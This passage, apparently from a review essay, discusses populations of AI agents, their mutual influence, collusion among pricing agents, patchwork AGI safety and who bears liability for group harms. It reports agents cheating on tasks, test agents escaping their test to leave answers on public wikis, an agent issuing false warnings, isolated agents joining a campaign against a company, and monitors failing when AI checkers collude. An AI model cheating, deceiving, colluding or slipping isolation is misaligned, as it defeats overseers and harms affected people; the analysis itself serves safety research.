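These tests could miss some kinds of influence. Suppose an agent reads a post and takes up its topic in one of its own next 20 posts, and that post's similarity to the one it read rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The average over all 20 rises by only 0.03. Agents probably also comment on posts that already match their interests, which leaves less room for their later posts to move closer. And an agent could learn something on Moltbook that it uses only in its work for its owner, which a study of posts would not detect. Still, people who join a community usually pick up some of its topics and style, and these agents showed little sign of doing so.

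Language-model agents can influence one another. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked in teams and could cheat on a task. The researchers randomly assigned what one teammate said. Agents cheated more if the teammate admitted to cheating, and less if it honestly reported that a test was still failing. The honest message had the larger effect. Among DeepSeek agents that cheated, 35.6% claimed that cheating was normal after reading a teammate's message that said so, compared with 2.1% otherwise.

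The effect of the teammate's message in this experiment depended on when it arrived. GPT and Kimi agents had usually cheated by then, so it could not change their decision. DeepSeek and Qwen agents usually tried an honest solution first, and the message influenced them. However, the experiment covered only a single task. An agent on Moltbook reads its owner's files repeatedly, while a comment it once answered may never appear in its prompt again. This may explain why agents that are easily influenced in the moment hardly change over weeks.

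### Agents that lasted about an hour

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses about 15,000 edits that AI agents made to a few small, public German wikis between 24 May and 22 June 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents, and each had to answer a series of timed questions using public statistics. The agents discovered that they could edit the wikis from inside the test and, without being asked to cooperate, began to leave questions and answers for other agents that had not got as far. OpenAI's system destroyed each agent's workspace after the test, but the messages remained on the wikis.

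The study follows 1,201 usernames that wrote on pages about the test questions. A typical username was active for two hours. No agent remembered anything from an earlier run, so one generation could pass something to the next only through the wiki. Pages there typically stayed up for about fifteen days.

New agents mostly copied what they could see, in proportion to how common it was. A page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing from that list. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs. Agents also copied wording. Some called the fourth round of the test "R4" and others "#4", and newcomers tended to use whichever was more common on the page they were editing.

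De Marzo and colleagues describe the choice between two forms, A and B, by

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where ρ is the share of form A among the examples already on the page. The numbers μ_A and μ_B are the chances that an agent writes A or B out of habit, whatever it sees. For terms invented on the wiki, such as "R4", the two add up to 0.09 on average. For habits of style, such as whether to write "1,234" or "1234", they add up to 0.28.

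To add turnover to this formula, suppose each generation of agents sees only what the previous one wrote. The influence of the first generation's choice is then multiplied by 0.91 each generation for invented terms and by 0.72 for habits of style. After ten generations, about 39% of it remains for invented terms but less than 4% for habits. A population of similar models can therefore keep a new word for some time, but it soon returns to its models' default punctuation. On the actual wiki, old examples stayed on the page, which would slow this decline.

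Usernames changed faster, with about two of the five most common name parts dropping out of the top five from one day to the next. A simple model reproduces this kind of turnover by having each newcomer copy every part of its name from one of the last 30 names, with a 7% chance of inventing something new. The last 30 names predicted a newcomer's choice far better than the 30 before them.

The wiki is the clearest case so far of practices passing between agents that mostly never met, but it is a limited test of turnover. Most activity took place within a single week, and agents usually stopped editing a page about an hour after the first edit, so many of the agents that copied from a page may have been running at the same time as the ones they copied. The wiki also records only what each agent could have read, not what it did read. Each page belonged to one set of questions, so agents may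 have written alike partly because they had the same task. That explanation is less likely for invented terms, which an agent would seldom produce without having seen them.

### What dying agents leave behind in TerraLingua

Researchers at Cognizant, an information technology company, and the University of Texas at Austin designed TerraLingua, a simulated world, to study turnover directly. Language-model agents with limited lifespans move around a grid, collect food for energy, talk to nearby agents, and reproduce. They can also create "artefacts", pieces of text that remain after their creators die and that later agents can read and modify.

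*TerraLingua* (2026) argues that because language models' parameters are usually fixed, a population of agents built on them has to accumulate knowledge in its surroundings rather than inside its members. For culture to build up over generations, agents must copy earlier work accurately, keep the changes that help, and improve on them. The paper reports that agents developed cooperative norms and a division of labour, tried to govern one another, and produced branching families of artefacts in which later texts built on earlier ones. It traces differences between runs to particular inventions and forms of organisation.

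Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes agents that recorded routes for others to follow. Many wrote farewell notes shortly before they died, and some gave their remaining energy to a neighbour. In one run, an agent created a "Command Beacon" to order everyone to report to a certain square, and others responded with a "Freedom Manifesto". One agent posted a false warning about food so it could collect the food without competition.

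These examples vary in value as evidence. The farewell notes are striking, but an agent could write one without ever having read another agent's. The agents knew they were mortal, and language models have learned from many stories in which the dying leave last words. The notes would be evidence of a tradition only if their form depended on what earlier agents in the same run had happened to write. The route notes are more promising, because a later agent can use one to find its way and then correct it.

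The agent that gave the false food warning pursued its own interest at the expense of the others, which the wiki agents had little reason to do.

The analysis also calls for some caution because it relies on the "AI Anthropologist", a program that uses language models to observe the agents and interpret their behaviour. The program does not intervene, so it cannot push the agents towards interesting behaviour. But a language model may readily label dramatic messages between other language models as "governance". A measure that needs no interpretation would be more convincing. For example, researchers could delete all the artefacts halfway through some runs and check whether later generations survive for less time in those runs than in the others.

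### How the populations score

By contrast, a fourth population, the AI Village, is a public project in which a small group of agents, each with its own computer, talk in a shared chat. The organisers usually give them one shared goal, such as raising money for charity. While they share a goal, the agents form a unified system.

The table shows how each population scores on the three questions that distinguish a coding team from a market, and then on the four properties that Lee and colleagues require of a society.

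| | Moltbook | Wiki agents | TerraLingua | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose goals do the agents serve?** | Their owners', as far as anyone can tell | Each agent's own test | Each agent's own survival | Usually one goal for all |
| **Who decides which agents belong?** | Owners | OpenAI's testing system | Births and deaths in the simulation | The organisers |
| **Where do decisions happen?** | With each agent and its owner | With each agent | With each agent | With each agent |
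| **Individualised objectives** | Likely but unproven | Separate, with little conflict | Present | Usually absent |
| **Rules and governance** | Weak | Almost none | Simulated physics, plus the agents' own attempts | The organisers' rules |
| **Autonomy** | Uncertain | High | High within the simulation | High |
| **Scale and complexity** | Large, with shallow contact | Over a thousand usernames, with brief contact | Laboratory scale, with lasting records | Small |

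Lee and colleagues regard Moltbook as a strong example of scale and complexity. This seems too generous, because their definition requires sustained interaction as well as a large population. Moltbook has had many agents, but the evidence on its threads and on influence suggests that most had only brief contact with each other.

Its rules are also limited. Votes give agents a reputation score, but only about 0.3% of votes are downvotes. Ruan examined the wider OpenClaw ecosystem for 64 functions that institutions might perform, such as resolving disputes, and found public evidence for at most 19% of them. Even these were not coordinated with one another.

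### Early societies or agents side by side

On one reading, these populations are early-stage societies. Attention on Moltbook follows patterns familiar from human networks. A few posts attract very large discussions while most attract almost none, and a ten-hour-old post receives comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. *MoltNet* also cites a study by Manik and Wang, who found that posts containing instructions for agents were more likely to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Such warnings could be the start of a social norm.

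On the other reading, the agents mostly post side by side. Developers train language models to warn about unsafe actions, so an agent might give the same warning even if it had never met another agent. The human-like patterns of attention are also weak evidence of a society. Some pages on the wiki attracted many more writers than others. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this with a model in which newcomers start a new page about a quarter of the time and otherwise pick one at random from the last 100 edits. In the model, 2.8% of pages have 20 or more usernames, compared with 3.1% on the wiki, even though the model's agents have no relationships, preferences or goals. A few pages should therefore become popular wherever newcomers can see only recent activity.

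The second reading fits the evidence from Moltbook better. Most agents left, those that stayed rarely had long exchanges, and contact did not measurably change what they wrote. The wiki agents are harder to classify. They clearly influenced one another, but they had almost nothing to disagree about and no way to settle a dispute. In the older vocabulary, they were a swarm. TerraLingua comes closest to having both separate interests and a lasting record, although its designers built scarcity, lifespans and artefacts into the world to produce such behaviour.

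Researchers could decide between the two readings by looking for a practice that starts by chance in one community and continues there, but not in similar communities, after every agent that started it has left. On a platform like Moltbook, they could take 40 communities whose agents run on similar models and introduce one harmless method of labelling posts in 20 of them and a different one in the other 20. Once the membership had turned over completely, they would count the communities that still mainly used the labelling method they had started with.

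If newcomers ignored local practice, about 20 communities would match their starting form by chance. The same number would match if all the agents went back to the form their models preferred, because exactly half the communities started with that form. If 26 or more matched, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since independent coin tosses would produce that many matches only about 4% of the time. The communities would then be preserving a practice that none of their present members had brought with them.

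A positive result would not show how strongly the practice bound the agents. A newcomer might copy the local label only because doing so had no disadvantage. The researchers could test this by making the other label slightly better for the newcomers' owners, for instance by having it bring their posts more readers. Agents that served only their owners would then switch unless they were penalised for it. If they kept the local label because other members ignored or rejected posts without it, the community would be enforcing a rule on agents that had reasons to break it.

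## Whether the distinction changes who is responsible and what must be made safe

If one company owns every agent in a group, it can test them together before release and shut them all down if something goes wrong. Anyone the group harms knows which company to complain to. In the market of purchasing agents, each owner can test and stop only its own agent. Safety there depends on the platform's rules, penalties for breaking them, and knowing whose agent did what. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that safety is a property of the institutions in which agents operate as well as of individual models.

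The contrast is blurred because a society of agents with many owners can meet on a site that has a single owner. Ruan reports that Meta bought one such site, Moltbook, in March 2026. Meta can change the site's rules or close it, but the owners still write their agents' instruction files.

### Testing agents together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

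Their experiment on miscoordination used two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They trained one on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which they describe as telling drivers to move left. Both then drove on a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Testing either model against its own country's rules would probably have found nothing wrong.

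A company that ran both cars could find this fault by testing them together. Separate companies would have to cooperate, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number of agents. If 50 companies each release one agent, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, and every update changes some of them. Hammond and colleagues add that companies may not want to share commercially sensitive systems, and suggest that governments could help organise joint tests.

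### How pricing agents reach a high price

Collusion can occur even when every agent does exactly what its owner wants. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and buy fuel at the same wholesale price. Each has an agent that adds either 8 or 10 cents a litre to that price. Drivers buy 10,000 litres a day in total. The stations share these sales equally if their prices match. Otherwise the cheaper station sells 8,000 litres. The table shows daily profits in euros, with station A's first.

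| | B adds 10 cents | B adds 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| **A adds 10 cents** | 500, 500 | 200, 640 |
| **A adds 8 cents** | 640, 200 | 400, 400 |

Both owners tell their agents to earn as much as possible and never to contact the other station. An inspector tests A's agent against a rival whose price stays fixed. Whether the rival adds 10 cents or 8, the agent earns more by adding 8. The agent passes because it picks the lower price every time.

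On the road, the rival can change its price. Suppose both stations start at 10 cents, sell fuel evenly through the day and check each other's prices every hour. If A cuts to 8 cents, it earns about €5.80 more in the first hour. B then matches the cut, and A earns about €4.20 an hour less than before the cut, so it loses everything it gained within an hour and a half. An agent that learns from its own earnings will discover this by trial and stop cutting.

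The agents can also go up from 8 cents to 10. If A goes first, it loses about €8.30 in the first hour. If B then follows, A earns €4.20 an hour more than before and recovers its loss in two hours. B has a reason to follow if A returns to 8 cents whenever B stays there, because in the long run B then earns €500 a day by following and €400 by staying. Once both stations charge the higher price, drivers pay €200 a day more in total. Neither agent has lied, disobeyed its owner or sent a message.

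Speed makes the high price easier to sustain. If B's manager changed prices by hand once a week, A would earn an extra €980 from a price cut before B responded. B would then have to keep its price low for almost ten days to cancel that gain.

Hammond and colleagues report a study by Assad and others (2020) of German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing software became widespread from 2017. Adopting the software raised margins over the regional wholesale price by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally, and by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues think these results strongly suggest that the software learned to collude.

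Higher margins alone don't prove collusion. The software also used weather data and past prices, so it might have been better at charging more when demand was high. But the larger effect in two-station markets fits collusion well, since a high price is easier to sustain when only one rival has to match it. The price drivers pay rises by a much smaller percentage than the margin. In the example above, a 25% increase in the margin raises the pump price by only 1.3% if the wholesale price is €1.50.

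Prices can run away without collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million, which helped neither seller. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading when prices move too sharply, could have stopped them, but it wouldn't help with the petrol stations, where the price rises by only two cents and stays there.

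Language-model agents can collude too. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with competing profit goals divided markets between them without being told to. Ruan cites work by Pierucci and others in which banning collusion in the agents' prompts, as an owner might do, failed, while a system outside the models that enforced rules as they ran suppressed it. This is good evidence for regulating the market as well as the agents, although a regulator can see a simulated market much more clearly than a real one.

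### Abilities and goals at the level of the group

A group may also be able to do what none of its members can. Hammond and colleagues describe a study in which Jones and others combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had fewer safeguards. Single models produced vulnerable code in fewer than 3% of attempts, while the combination did so in 43%. Neither developer could have learned this by testing its own model. Responsibility is still fairly clear here, because a person chose to combine the models for a harmful purpose.

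Responsibility would be less clear if the purpose arose from the group. Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group when that helps predict what the group will do. They imagine moderation programs on a social network, each of which only tries to increase engagement or remove unpopular content. Together, the programs might steer users' political views so consistently that an observer could best predict the programs' behaviour by treating that steering as their goal.

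This remains speculative. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and no obviously risky example in simpler systems. But a regulator can act without such an example. The petrol stations overcharge drivers whether or not the pair has a goal of its own, and the regulator can measure the overcharge directly.

### General ability spread over many agents

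Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply the same concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define AGI as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. Most safety research assumes that one company will build such a system and can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general ability might first appear in a network of narrower agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI".

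Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. None of them could write the report alone. If enough agents with different skills can find and hire each other, the network might eventually handle almost any task. They expect economic pressure towards such networks, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and a top general model costs too much for most jobs.

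Kim and colleagues found no average gain from adding agents, but they gave all the systems the same tools. A patchwork would depend on agents having different tools, so this result may not count against it. A more serious difficulty is that better general models could make the specialists unnecessary. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists might still be slightly cheaper, but that would sustain the network only if finding and coordinating them cost less than the saving.

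A patchwork might not emerge at a clear moment. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better orchestrator could suddenly connect existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. To show that an ability belongs to the network, a tester would also have to give the best single agent the same tools and computing budget and confirm that it still fails the task.

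They propose four layers of protection: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer independently misses one harmful action in ten, all four together miss only one in 10,000. But if one harmful action in 20 can get past every layer for the same reason, the four together miss at least that many.

When agents and their monitors run on similar models, they may tend to miss the same problems. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in using copies of one model, because the copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. Hammond and colleagues warn that similarly trained agents might collude or fail together. They are particularly concerned about safety schemes in which one AI system checks another, because these stop working if the two cooperate. Both effects could occur in the same group, where similarity would make the agents easier to coordinate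 but their checks on each other less reliable.

The first layer, market design, includes keeping agents inside a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from the open internet and real financial systems. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and people would check their outputs before they had any effect outside the sandbox. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a sandbox permeable if activity can cross its boundary, and suggests that high-risk industries might first test agents in an impermeable sandbox. If a sandbox arises without a designer and is fully permeable, its agents are taking part in the ordinary economy.

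Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about a patchwork of agents that forms spontaneously, but this is also the hardest case for the proposal, because somebody has to build and guard a sandbox. A platform owner can do this for agents on its own site. Agents that find each other through open protocols have no such owner, so a government would have to require a sandbox or the companies would have to agree on one.

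### Ruan's audit of OpenClaw

Ruan, of the NetX Foundation, tried to measure how far the OpenClaw ecosystem is from having the institutions it needs. The audit divides each of Parsons's four requirements for a viable social system into four, which gives sixteen institutions, including one that makes rules, one that enforces them and one that hears appeals. Ruan then asked four yes-or-no questions about each institution, 64 in total.

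| Question | Institutions with evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does it have the technical infrastructure it needs? | 9 |
| Does it have working procedures? | 3 |
| Does it coordinate with the other institutions? | 0 |
| Does it rest on stated values or principles? | 0 |

Ruan's figure of "at most 19%" comes from the twelve positive answers. "At most" is too strong, because Ruan's more generous scoring gives 19 positive answers, or 30%. The strictest scoring gives 17%. Ruan also describes the total as a lower bound, since an audit of public evidence can't detect private arrangements. "About a fifth" would be a fairer summary. Two researchers scored the questions separately and agreed closely.

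OpenClaw has payment systems, digital wallets and a registry of skills, and its maintainers scan skills for malware and respond to security faults. But Ruan found no way to appeal a penalty, and compares the arrangement to a city with police but no courts. After the malicious-skills attack on ClawHub, the maintainers added scanning and a way to hide suspect entries, but according to Ruan, the attacker lost neither money nor standing.

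One objection is that Parsons's scheme assumes social systems tend towards integration, with their parts adjusting to support the whole. Some agents will have owners who profit from deception, and these agents will try to get around institutions. Ruan accepts this but replies that the scheme specifies what to build and does not predict that agents will comply. Designers would still need game theory and secure technology to protect each institution against cheats.

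This reply justifies keeping the checklist but limits what the score can show. The score can't establish that an existing institution would survive a determined attack, or that the ecosystem needs a missing one. Ruan describes the full set of sixteen as an untested design recommendation. Adding institutions one at a time can also do harm. For example, if a platform starts to exclude agents before it has an appeals process, an honest agent excluded by mistake has no way to regain access.

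### Groups that cross the line

The two petrol stations look to a driver like branches of one company, but they have different owners, and each agent serves only its own station. Each keeps its price high because cutting it doesn't pay. A regulator could change that by letting each station offer discounts that its rival can't see for a week. A cut would then bring in €980 before the rival responded, and the high price would probably collapse. The same measure would achieve nothing if one company owned both stations, since it would have no reason to undercut itself. So even where colluding agents have the same effect as one agent, the regulator has to know that there are two to choose a remedy.

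The opposite case is a group with one operator but no designer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated came into contact, and that some 700 of them joined a common effort against another company, Hugging Face.

An operator in this position has the same powers it would have over a unified system. It can stop every agent, inspect the records and change the conditions of the next run, and it is the obvious party to answer for the result. Common ownership therefore matters more for assigning responsibility than whether anyone intended the agents to be a group. But the operator can't rely on testing the agents one at a time, because such tests don't show what they do once they are in contact. The need to test them together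 depends on whether they could influence each other, even by a route the operator believes it has closed.

### When several owners' agents cause one harm

People or organisations have to bear responsibility, at least for now. Sifakis argues that an agent can be accountable only if it acts intentionally, understands the norms that apply to it and bears the consequences of what it does, and that current AI systems don't meet these conditions. A group of AI agents might count as a group agent in List's sense but, unlike a company, have no assets of its own from which to pay damages.

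The parties who might be held responsible are usually the provider, which develops and supplies an agent, and the deployer, which uses it. Hammond and colleagues identify two legal difficulties, the first of which arises even with a single agent. Liability often depends on showing that someone had a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, both may escape liability. In early 2025, there was little case law on what either should expect an AI agent to do.

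The second difficulty is dividing responsibility among several agents. Suppose a theatre's website can handle 600 requests a minute. Ten people have agents that look for returned tickets, and each agent checks the site 100 times a minute, which the site's rules allow. Together the agents send 1,000 requests a minute, so the site fails for an evening and the theatre loses €9,000 in sales.

If any one agent had been absent, the other nine would still have sent 900 requests and the site would still have failed. Each owner can therefore truthfully say that its agent made no difference, even though the ten agents together caused the whole loss. Tomašev and colleagues call the general difficulty of tracing accountability in large systems the "problem of many hands".

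The theatre may recover nothing from the agents' owners, because each agent kept to the rules and an ordinary user had no reason to expect nine others. The theatre's case would be stronger if the site had failed in the same way the week before and the owners knew. If one provider had supplied all ten agents and set them to check 100 times a minute, it would have been better placed than any user to foresee the total. Similarly, a study such as the one on German petrol stations may make it harder for companies that install pricing software to claim that nobody could have expected high prices.

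If a court did find the owners at fault, Hammond and colleagues suggest that an existing doctrine, joint and several liability, could help divide responsibility among them. It lets a victim claim the full amount from any responsible party, who can then usually seek contributions from the others. Suppose the theatre can trace only four of the ten owners. If each owed only a tenth of the loss, the theatre would recover €3,600. Under joint and several liability it could recover all €9,000, which would cost the four owners €2,250 each if they split it evenly.

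The doctrine protects the victim at the expense of the owners who are easiest to find. They pay two and a half times their equal share, while the six untraceable owners pay nothing, so owners have a reason to stay anonymous. For this kind of liability to work, a platform would have to link every agent to an owner before letting it in.

### After the group has dispersed

By the time the theatre works out what happened, the group may no longer exist, because some of the ticket agents have stopped running and the rest have moved to other sites. If the group was only an aggregate in French's sense, it never had any responsibility apart from that of its members, so the theatre needs a list of the agents that were using the site that evening. A later list would include newcomers that did nothing and omit agents that had left.

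A unified system presents less of a problem because the company that ran the subagents still exists after the orchestrator dismisses them, and it can't use their dismissal to escape a claim. The same is true of each ticket agent's owner. The main problem when agents disperse is the loss of evidence. An operator that deletes an agent may also delete its instructions, its messages and the record of which model it used, and these could show whether the owner took reasonable care.

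Ruan proposes that a platform record each agent's model, operator and skills when it enters. For the theatre, the platform would also have to record when each agent left and keep the records long enough for someone to make a claim. This would reduce privacy, because the same records would reveal what every honest owner had been looking for. As a compromise, the platform could keep them sealed unless a victim can show that a harm occurred.

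Records don't help if an owner has no money or lives outside the court's jurisdiction. Ruan also suggests that owners deposit money, which they would lose if their agents broke the rules. A platform could hold each deposit for some time after the agent leaves. If each of the ten ticket owners had left €1,000 with the site for 90 days, the €10,000 would cover the theatre's loss, including the shares of owners it couldn't trace. The site would need a rule that let it use the deposits to cover such losses, since none of these agents broke the existing rule.

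Deposits of this size would not cover a loss of €50,000, and much larger ones would keep out people who only want a theatre ticket. A deposit is also poor evidence of good conduct because, as Ruan acknowledges, a rich owner can put down a large sum for a badly prepared agent, while a careful owner may be able to afford very little.
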